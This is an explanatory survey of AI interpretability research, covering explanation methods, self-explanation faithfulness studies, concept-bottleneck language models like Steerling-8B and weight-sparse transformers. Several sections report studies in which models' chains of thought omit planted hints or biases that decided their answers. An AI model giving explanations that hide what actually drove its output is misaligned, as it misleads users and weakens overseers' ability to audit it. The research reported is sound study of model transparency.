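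They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on variations of the input and shows the weights. Anchor gives a condition under which the output usually stays the same. The prototype method shows the most similar known example, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that reverses the output. The composite method combines all four. The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did".

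| Explanation | Change in accuracy, reviews | Change in accuracy, income | Rating, reviews | Rating, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 points | +11.3 points | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Before they saw explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. The only clear improvement in the table is LIME's on income, with a margin of error of about 9 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, the only clear improvement was 9.5 points for the prototype method in counterfactual simulation. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce one on average, so the evidence that any of these explanations helped is fairly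 weak. But the margins of error are so wide that some of the other methods could also have helped undetected.

The ratings were a poor guide to usefulness. Students gave the composite explanations of income predictions the second-highest rating, but the students' accuracy hardly changed. For reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated from individual answers that a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is consistent with no relationship.

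One of their examples shows how an explanation can be accurate and still not help. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model switched to negative. Even with explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive output likely, which gave students no information about the output without that word. LIME gave all three replaced words tiny weights, so a reader would not have expected the output to change.

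### Plausible explanations that predict the wrong answer

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these explanations help people predict how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 will answer other questions. In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it isn't.

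For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. Three people who had passed a qualifying exam then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The explanation's precision is the share of these implied answers that the model gave. If the explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the precision is 5/6, or 83%.

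On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. This is not very good, since guessing would be right about half the time. There was no control group, so some of the correct predictions may have come from the readers' own knowledge of the topics. The test does detect bad explanations, however. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision dropped from 83% to 38%.

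They expected reasoning written before the answer (a chain of thought) to be more precise than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the reasoning to reach its answer, but they found no clear difference.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01), although raters agreed moderately well with each other (0.39). This is a bad sign for training chatbots on human approval, which rewards explanations that people like, because people seem unable to tell which explanations will help them predict the model.

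### Influences that models don't mention

A model's explanations of itself are the easiest to obtain of all the explanations in use. They take one extra request and no access to the model's internals, and explaining a larger model this way doesn't require a larger dictionary or a new transcoder. If these explanations were faithful, they would solve much of the problem of scaling.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models' explanations often leave out what decided the answer. The researchers reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported this choice without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

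Anthropic applied the same idea to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

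The same can happen without a planted hint. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared the concepts that a model's explanation implied were influential with those that actually influenced its answer. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some explanations of medical answers were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) objects that a missing hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful. When models were allowed to reason at greater length, they mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Hints could also affect the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it. For example, the professor's remark might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for (A), which might then lead it to answer (A). The chain of thought would be incomplete, but not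 made up afterwards. The objection is fair, although a user who reads the argument still won't learn that the professor's remark influenced the answer.

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve. If a model ignores the professor's hint, the tester can't check whether its explanation discloses the hint's influence, and the explanation may still leave out other influences.

### Fewer wrong predictions with self-explanations

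Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much self-explanations help a reader predict a model, without planting hints. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets. For example, a model might receive a patient's record, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. Five language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The second patient usually differed in only one or two respects, such as age and type of chest pain. Because this patient also came from the dataset, the method avoids strange edits like "devoid events".

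The explanations helped readers predict the behaviour of all 18 models. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the readers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which eliminated 11 to 37% of their errors (the normalised gain). This gain grew with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among commercial models.

Some of the remaining errors come from the model's inconsistency rather than the explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run is not conclusive. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by asking two models every question repeatedly. Always predicting the most common answer to each question would have given a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 36% and 35%, so inconsistent answers explain less than half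 of the shortfall.

Between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it prefers not to act. But when the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The normalised gain was only 6% on such dilemmas, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes.

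Mayne and colleagues then replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations improved predictions more for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. The difference is small, however. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease.

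### How an explanation can help and still omit a cause

The results on hints and on prediction are compatible. Suppose the bank's model rejects everyone with a low income, and also everyone from a certain district. Of 100 new applicants, 50 have low incomes, and 10 of the other 50 live in the district, so the model rejects 60. Its explanation is always that it decides by income.

A reader who believes this explanation will predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly. If the reader would have got 70 right without it, the normalised gain is 20/30, or 67%, which is far higher than any model achieved in the study by Mayne and colleagues. But the explanation doesn't mention the district, and all ten wrong predictions are about people who live there. Someone checking the model for discrimination could not detect it from the average.

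Mayne and colleagues looked for a pattern like this by checking which changes to a record made misleading explanations more common. In the income task, changing a person's education or occupation did, while changing their race, sex or age made almost no difference. This is reassuring for that task, but Matton and colleagues found hidden social bias in another. Mayne and colleagues also caution that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, and models with such an incentive might behave differently.

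### Improving an explanation by contradicting it

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, use a different test. They add the opposite of an explanation to the prompt and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, a model answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. The tester asks again, but first states that similar poles pull each other closer. If the answer changes to "yes", the explanation passes. In symbols, the score is

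fidelity = f(X) − f(X | ¬E)

where f(X) is the model's output on question X, and ¬E is the opposite of explanation E.

FaithLM also uses the score to improve explanations. A language model receives its earlier explanations with their scores and writes a new one, stopping when the answer changes or after 20 rounds. In the 2024 preprint of *FaithLM*, the resulting explanations scored 0.96 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.70 for explanations from a single request and 0.47 for chains of thought.

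These numbers probably make the explanations look better than they are. The search stops when the answer changes, and an explanation passes the test if the answer changes, so a high score is close to guaranteed if the search works at all. The test may also measure how easily a false statement in the prompt changes a model's answer. Suppose a model correctly answers that Paris is the capital of France, and its explanation just repeats that. Adding "Paris is not the capital of France" might change the answer if the model tends to go along with its prompt, so an empty explanation would pass. If the model instead ignored the false statement, even a true explanation would fail.

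In the preprint, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 generated the explanations for two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. They had no access to the smaller models' internals, so they produced guesses at the reasons and kept those that scored well. The explanations also became more similar to ones written by people, which makes them more plausible but doesn't make them more faithful.

### What a model can report about itself

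A model might be unable to describe its own processing accurately even if it tried. Gurnee and colleagues studied which of a model's internal representations the model can put into words. They used the J-lens, which gives a direction in activation space for each word in the vocabulary. They define the J-space as the part of an activation that a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25, can account for. The J-space never made up more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

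To test whether reports depend on this small part, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which was 6 to 7% of it, and the rest. They then tried to replace the chosen concept with another, such as soccer with rugby, using one part at a time and adjusting both to the same strength. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the part inside the J-space, and in 5% when they used the rest. That 5% fell to zero when they also kept the new concept out of the J-space at later layers.

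Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment involving a task the model does automatically, continuing a passage in the same language. Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The representation Claude used to report the language was therefore separate from the one it used to write in it.

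The 10% figure measures the size of a representation, not its importance, so it does not mean that models can report only a tenth of the reasons for their answers. Even for a concept that a model can report, such as soccer, most of the representation lies outside the J-space. The figure may also be too low, because the lens is limited to single tokens. And a model can sometimes explain an automatic process correctly by inference, as a person could explain that they wrote in Spanish because they were answering a letter in Spanish. Such inference requires no access to the process, which may be why other models' explanations worked nearly as well in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

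Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that when researchers add a concept to a model's activations, the model can sometimes notice and identify it. But identifying a state does not explain what that state does, as Šekrst and Geld argue about NLAs.

### Language models in place of human readers

The readers in Mayne and colleagues' study were all language models. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models, and compared their predictions before and after they saw self-explanations. According to Mayne and colleagues, it also had positive results, though in a single domain.

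Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Unsupervised Concept-based Explanation for Language*, propose using language models as substitute users, called user-LLMs. A user-LLM receives an explanation made of concepts that a method has found inside a model, and predicts the model's outputs from it. This tests the concepts and their presentation together, since a good concept with a confusing label won't help the user. Poché and colleagues report that user-LLMs ranked explanation methods consistently.

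Consistent rankings do not show that people would rank the methods in the same order. Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by measuring how often language models and people inferred the same answer from an explanation. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
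| Yes-or-no questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. On the second task this is weak evidence that it can substitute for them, because people hardly agreed. The GPT-3 result shows that a weak model can be a bad substitute. A very strong model might be one too, because it could use a long list of features that a person would give up on, or pick up patterns in the wording that people overlook. If it had learned from much the same text as the model it was predicting, it might also predict that model well without any explanation, leaving less room for the explanation to improve its predictions.

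User-LLMs are therefore most useful for narrowing many methods down to a few worth testing on people. They can't show whether a tired doctor would read an explanation carefully or trust it too much.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People have also learned from a network's internal concepts without any words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Schut and colleagues (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) looked for directions in its activations that represented concepts human players might not know. They kept a concept only if it was unusual in human games and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. The weaker version stood in for a human student, much like a user-LLM, but the researchers then tested the concepts on people too.

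Four grandmasters first solved chess puzzles chosen to illustrate the concepts. They then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. To solve a puzzle, they had to find AlphaZero's move, so their scores measured how well they could predict the program. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

Four people are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be for other players. The study also compared the grandmasters with their own earlier scores rather than with players who had practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The grandmasters were among the best players in the world and had years of experience in finding the idea behind a move, so a less expert reader might need an explanation in words.

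## Language models built to be interpretable

Developers trained most of the networks described so far only to perform well, and researchers tried to explain them afterwards. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant parole, need models designed to be readable. An explanation of an opaque model can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, the model would be unnecessary. Rudin also argued that readable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of past offences.

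A short list of rules can predict reoffending, but writing an essay takes a large network, so developers of language models try to make part of that network understandable. The company Guide Labs adds a layer of named concepts just before the output, while researchers at OpenAI have trained models with very few connections.

### Predicting through concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates whether each concept on a list is present and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes this as

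ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

where x is the input, ĉ is the list of concept values and ŷ is the answer. For example, a bird classifier might compute

swan score = 3 × long neck + 2 × white feathers + 1 × webbed feet − 4

and answer "swan" if the score is above zero. On a photograph of a swan with its neck folded back, the model might find white feathers and webbed feet but no long neck, for a score of −1. A person who spots the neck can change that concept from 0 to 1. The score rises to 2 and the answer becomes "swan". The drawback is that someone has to label the training photographs with every concept as well as the species.

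The concepts can also carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to tell swans from geese using only "webbed feet". Both birds have them, so the model should be right half the time. But if the concept value is 0.91 for swans and 0.97 for geese, the next stage can use the difference to classify every photograph correctly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow, which is 50 percentage points here. A person who corrects 0.91 to 1 would erase the leaked information and could make the answer wrong.

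Leakage also happens in practice. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even with high accuracy, although its concepts were uninformative.

A low leakage score can mean that a model doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on leakage, which is how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. The standard design scored 0.052, and a looser one, which gives each concept a whole vector, scored 0.098. A third scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

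### Named concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in February 2026 and described it fully that August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Language models wrote about 500 million short tags for passages of text, and software grouped the tags into 33,732 labels. Most of the labels are topics, and the rest cover tone and other attributes. A smaller model then labelled the whole training set, about 11 billion passages.

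The labels apply to passages, but Steerling estimates concepts at each token. Training therefore combines the estimates into the probability that a concept occurs at least once. If the estimates at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined probability is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.93

and training compares this with the passage's label.

No list of concepts covers everything in a text, so Steerling also learns 101,196 concepts without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. After training, people have to work out what these concepts mean, as they do with SAE features.

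Steerling's 32 transformer layers produce a final vector h at each token, as in an ordinary model. The concept module then splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by the strength of the concept, and û is the same for the discovered concepts. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts miss. Each word's score is the dot product of this sum with a fixed vector for the word, so it splits into the same three parts. A made-up score for "Paris" might look like this:

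| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Named concept "France" | 1.5 |
| Named concept "capital cities" | 0.5 |
| Discovered concepts | 6 |
| Remainder | 1 |
| Total | 9 |

Guide Labs measures the share of the score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. In this example, it is 8/9, or 89%. For Steerling, it was 88% in the base model and 89% after training to follow instructions, so 11 to 12% of the score bypasses the concepts. But this measure counts named and discovered concepts together. In the example, named concepts supply only 2/9 of the score, so a figure of 89% does not mean that a person could read 89% of the reasons for a word.

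*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reported that models with an earlier design, which had no remainder, performed almost as well as ordinary ones. The 2026 paper found that leaving out the remainder made performance much worse, and Guide Labs kept it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated almost half of the model's improvement over chance.

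### Agreement and validity

The Guide Labs team calls an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input:

|actual change in score − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error the tester is willing to accept. Validity means that training prepared the model for the kind of change used in the test, so the result is not just a reaction to an unfamiliar state.

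The team argues that methods applied after training don't guarantee both conditions:

| Method | Condition at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Agreement | The model may contain the information without using it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Agreement | A feature can help reconstruct an activation without affecting the output |
| Gradients | Agreement | The effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of a large one |
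| Removing words | Validity | The model may never have seen text with gaps |
| Written reasoning | Agreement | Nothing ties the text to the computation |

This argument concerns guarantees. Such methods can still show agreement in particular cases, as the attribution graph did when researchers swapped "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Validity is harder to establish for an ordinary model because its developers didn't train it on edited activations.

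Steerling's concept attributions exactly match the effect of removing a concept because the last step is addition. In the example, removing "France" lowers the score for "Paris" by exactly 1.5, as long as the remainder stays fixed. If the software recalculated the remainder, the remainder would grow by 1.5 and the score would still be 9. The exactness therefore comes from how Guide Labs defines the parts, and would hold even if the concepts were badly chosen.

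It also covers only the step from concepts to words. The 32 layers that produce h are as opaque as any other transformer's, so the attribution could show that "France" raised the score for "Paris" without showing how the model retrieved the capital. The Guide Labs team says its definition does not guarantee an account of every neuron or attention head. The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises a related worry that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. The named concepts do contribute to the final score, but the layers before them may have already determined the word for other reasons.

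### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns by restoring words replaced with a mask token, and it generates text by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens. Because Steerling, unlike most chatbots, is trained on text with masked words, masking a word in the prompt to see how the output changes meets the validity condition.

Guide Labs, however, computes its input highlights with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. This method runs the model on blends of the mask and the word, such as a vector halfway between the mask and "France". Training uses either the mask or the word, never a mixture, although the team describes the blends as states the model was trained on. Only the two ends of the path therefore meet the validity condition.

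To trace an output to training data, the software searches the 11 billion passages for those most similar to Steerling's output. When Guide Labs tested the search with passages from the collection, the right passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but not that a retrieved passage influenced the output, and the researchers say that they measure similarity, not causation. For example, if the model invented a false claim about Paris, the search would still return similar passages about Paris.

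### How much performance it costs

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that does not grow with the model. To test this, Guide Labs trained models with and without a concept module on a range of computing budgets, for both diffusion models and models that generate one token at a time.

In the fitted curves, the extra loss from adding concepts shrinks as compute grows. With ten times as much compute, loss fell by about 13% in ordinary next-token models and 15% in those with concepts. For diffusion models, the figures were about 12% and 15%. The team's explanation is that the fixed list of concepts affects small models most. The concept module makes up 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling.

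This is encouraging, but the results include both kinds of model only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Steerling used roughly 700 times the upper end of that range. Its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models.

At full size, Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models from other developers. The averages cover seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

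| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs says the base model comes within about 10% of the others' average, although they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction training, which makes the models more like the chatbots people use, the gap is about 26%. LLaDA is perhaps the fairest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, and it did much better on both sets of tests. But the models differ in data, design and compute, so none of these gaps measures how much the concept module reduces performance. To measure that, Guide Labs would need to train the same 8-billion-weight model without the module.

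Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a platform built on Steerling and invites potential partners to get in touch. All the Steerling measurements here are the company's own, and no outside group seems to have published a test of the model yet. The company has released the model, so other researchers could test it.

### Turning concepts up and down

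If a model uses its concepts, changing one should change what it writes. The Guide Labs team tested this by adding each of 72 concepts to the model's activations, and a judge model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active in the concept module, no matter how strongly the team added them. This steering was not valid by the team's own standard, because the model had never encountered added concepts in training.

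They fixed this by training Steerling to respond, with separate rewards for activating an added concept and for writing words associated with it. The combined score rose from 1.02 to 1.15, about the same as the 1.16 the earlier version scored when the prompt described the concept. The extra training makes steering more useful, but it also makes a successful test weaker evidence that the model relied on the concept in the first place.

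To suppress a concept, the software pushes activations away from it and lowers the scores of associated words:

new score = old score − s × ReLU(a)

where a measures how strongly the concept promotes the word and s sets the strength. Without the ReLU, suppressing a concept about publishing would lower the score of words such as "ISBN" but raise that of unrelated words with a negative a. In Guide Labs' example, "problem" and "breakpoints" went up.

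The evidence for suppression is mainly examples. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses suppression on a prompt that had led Steerling to write instructions for explosive devices, and the company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* gives other examples. Selected examples can't show how often suppression fails. A model could also describe a bomb without using the usual words for one, or through a discovered concept that nobody has labelled. A convincing test would count failures over many differently worded requests and compare them with those of an ordinary model told to avoid the subject.

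### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs tested its concept names by showing people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. People said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them incoherent in 17%. On a smaller set of 34 concepts, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from related concepts scored 2.72 or less.

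This is good evidence for the automatic names, but it concerns the labelled text, not the model. In a test of the model itself, a judge model rated how well the words that each concept in Steerling promoted most matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a good match with some noise.

It is less clear how well Steerling detects concepts. Its detection loss was 0.002, but a low loss is easy to achieve because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage contains eight concepts, about as many as the labelling software tends to find, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0022.

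Leakage is the more serious problem, because an attribution can be numerically correct while the concept's name is incomplete. The Guide Labs team gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. To limit leakage, the team often fed true labels to the output layer during the main training run instead of Steerling's own estimates. True labels are either 0 or 1, so they have no decimals that could carry extra information. But Steerling has no true labels when people use it, so the team phased them out in the last stages of training, which may have allowed leakage to return.

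Steerling's discovered concepts and remainder also make leakage hard to detect. Both are bypasses, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes as a direct route for information to reach the answer. A model with a bypass can legitimately be more accurate than its named concepts allow, so extra accuracy no longer indicates leakage. Guide Labs measures the overlap between named and discovered concepts, but only for linear relationships. That overlap nearly doubled during instruction training, from 1.5 to 2.9 on the company's scale.

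### Removing most of the connections

Guide Labs' concepts leave the transformer's layers unexplained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the layers themselves readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each table to zero after every training step. The share they kept fell gradually from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily mix many concepts, and a person can follow each connection.

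The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they fixed as many parts of the model as possible at their average activations while keeping the loss low. The circuits that remained had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

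The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so each bracket counts for less as the text gets longer. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is some of the best evidence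 for any explanation described so far, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Some parts of the models still did several jobs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of a small ordinary model.

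Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

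### Reaching models that already exist

Gao and colleagues conclude that building a leading model this way is infeasible. A concept module requires far fewer resources, and Guide Labs expects it to make up less than 1% of the weights in the largest models. But a developer would still have to label the training text, train a new model and accept an uncertain loss of performance. Neither approach directly explains the commercial models people already use.

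Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon.

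A bridge brings back the problem Rudin wanted to avoid, because the readable model is again a substitute that may work differently from the original. A bridge could still be useful on a narrow subject. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged sparse models only on text that involves behaviour such as deception or refusal, which would take far less compute than explaining everything a large model does.

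## Explanations with mathematical guarantees

OpenAI's researchers used their bracket-counting circuit to predict a mistake, but they could confirm the prediction only on the examples they tried. A proof would cover every input in a stated set. To prove that an explanation is faithful, a researcher has to write it as precisely as a program, state which inputs it covers and define what counts as a match with the network. Software then has to check every case, unless the researcher finds an argument that makes checking them all unnecessary. So far, this has worked only for very small networks, or for claims much narrower than an explanation of how the whole model works.

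### When a program matches a network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains neural networks with short programs. The paper calls a program a causal abstraction of a network if changing a value inside the program has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

One example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network works like a program that computes x + y and then adds z, and that it stores x + y at some location L. To test this, researchers run the program on (1, 2, 3) but replace its value for x + y with 9, the value from (4, 5, 6). The program outputs 9 + 3 = 12. They then make the same swap in the network by copying the activations at L from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds x + y, the network should also output 12. This swap is called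 an interchange intervention, and it resembles the swap of "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A single swap proves little. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the network would output 12 if L held the sum of any two of them. Copying from (4, 6, 9) instead would tell these possibilities apart:

| What L holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 6, 9) |
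|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. If the network agrees with the program on all of them, the tester has proved the claim about L. If the explanation also includes a location for z, the tester has to run more checks. In a similar example, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts swaps at two locations at once, each from a different input. For three digits, that would mean a billion combinations.

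A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. Researchers therefore test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share on which the program and the network agree. High accuracy is evidence for the explanation but doesn't prove it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this measure to study how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts.

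Swaps can still reveal a difference between a network and a program when their outputs match on every input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that gives the right answer on all four of its possible inputs. Its accuracy on swaps was 81.25%, because 6 of the 32 swaps made the network's output differ from the program's.

A partial match is harder to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. The model kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no program with a partial sum passed all the tests. They ask whether an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading if 70% of swaps succeed.

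The proposed solution is to use different programs for different inputs and to leave some inputs unexplained. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, a single program could explain at most about half of the 64 inputs without any failed swaps, while some combinations of programs explained 75 to 88%. The method assigns the remaining inputs a trivial program with no intermediate steps. In the addition task, such a program passed every test at every layer because it doesn't specify how the network gets the total. A perfect faithfulness score is therefore worth little unless the explanation also has some content.

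### A translation that does all the work

The value x + y may be spread over many neurons rather than having its own, so software has to search for a way to translate activations into the program's values and back. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, such as rotations of the activation space.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any program if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough translation can then identify the input from the activations, compute the program's values itself and supply activations that lead to the required output. In one experiment, language models had to finish sentences about Mary and John with the right name. Accuracy on swaps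 reached 100%, even though the models had random weights and had learned nothing.

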